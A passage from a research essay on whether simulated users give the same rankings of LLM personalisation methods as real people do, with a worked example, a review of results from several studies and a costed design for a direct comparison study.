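In the earlier example of settled and wavering people, 60% of all choices favour response X. A method that always offers X is right 60% of the time for both groups. A method that offers whatever the person chose last time is always right for settled people but right only 52% of the time for people who waver. If the simulated users are all settled and real people all waver, testing on the simulated users would favour the wrong method.

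But if some real people are settled, an unrealistic simulator can still rank the two methods correctly. Suppose a share s of people always repeat their choice and the rest waver. Copying is then right s + 0.52(1 − s) of the time, which exceeds 60% when s is above one-sixth. A simulator in which everyone is settled therefore gives the correct ranking for any population in which more than a sixth of people are settled.

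So far, results from synthetic data have held for real data in some experiments but not in others. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators greatly exaggerated the gap between ChatGPT and a fine-tuned LLaMA, but they ranked the two in the same order as people did. FSPO beat the original Llama with both synthetic and real users. HumanLM's training method looked successful on synthetic comments but made little progress on real ones. None of these experiments compared a whole set of personalisation methods.

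A direct test would rank perhaps five methods with simulated users, then rank them again with real people who judge the responses for themselves. It should include a pooled model and the control with a stranger's choices, so that a method can't rank highly just by improving responses for everyone. Splitting the human participants in half would show how closely two human rankings agree, which is the standard a simulator has to meet. Testing both PersonalLLM's blended users and FSPO's personas would show whether more detailed users produce a ranking closer to the human one.

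Such a test is affordable. A study needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Five methods make ten pairs, so the study would need about 7,800 choices, or roughly $10,000 at $1.30 each. Each participant would also have to make some choices first for the methods to learn from. Even then, the ranking of methods that people like almost equally would be unreliable, so the simulator should be judged on the pairs where people have a clear favourite.
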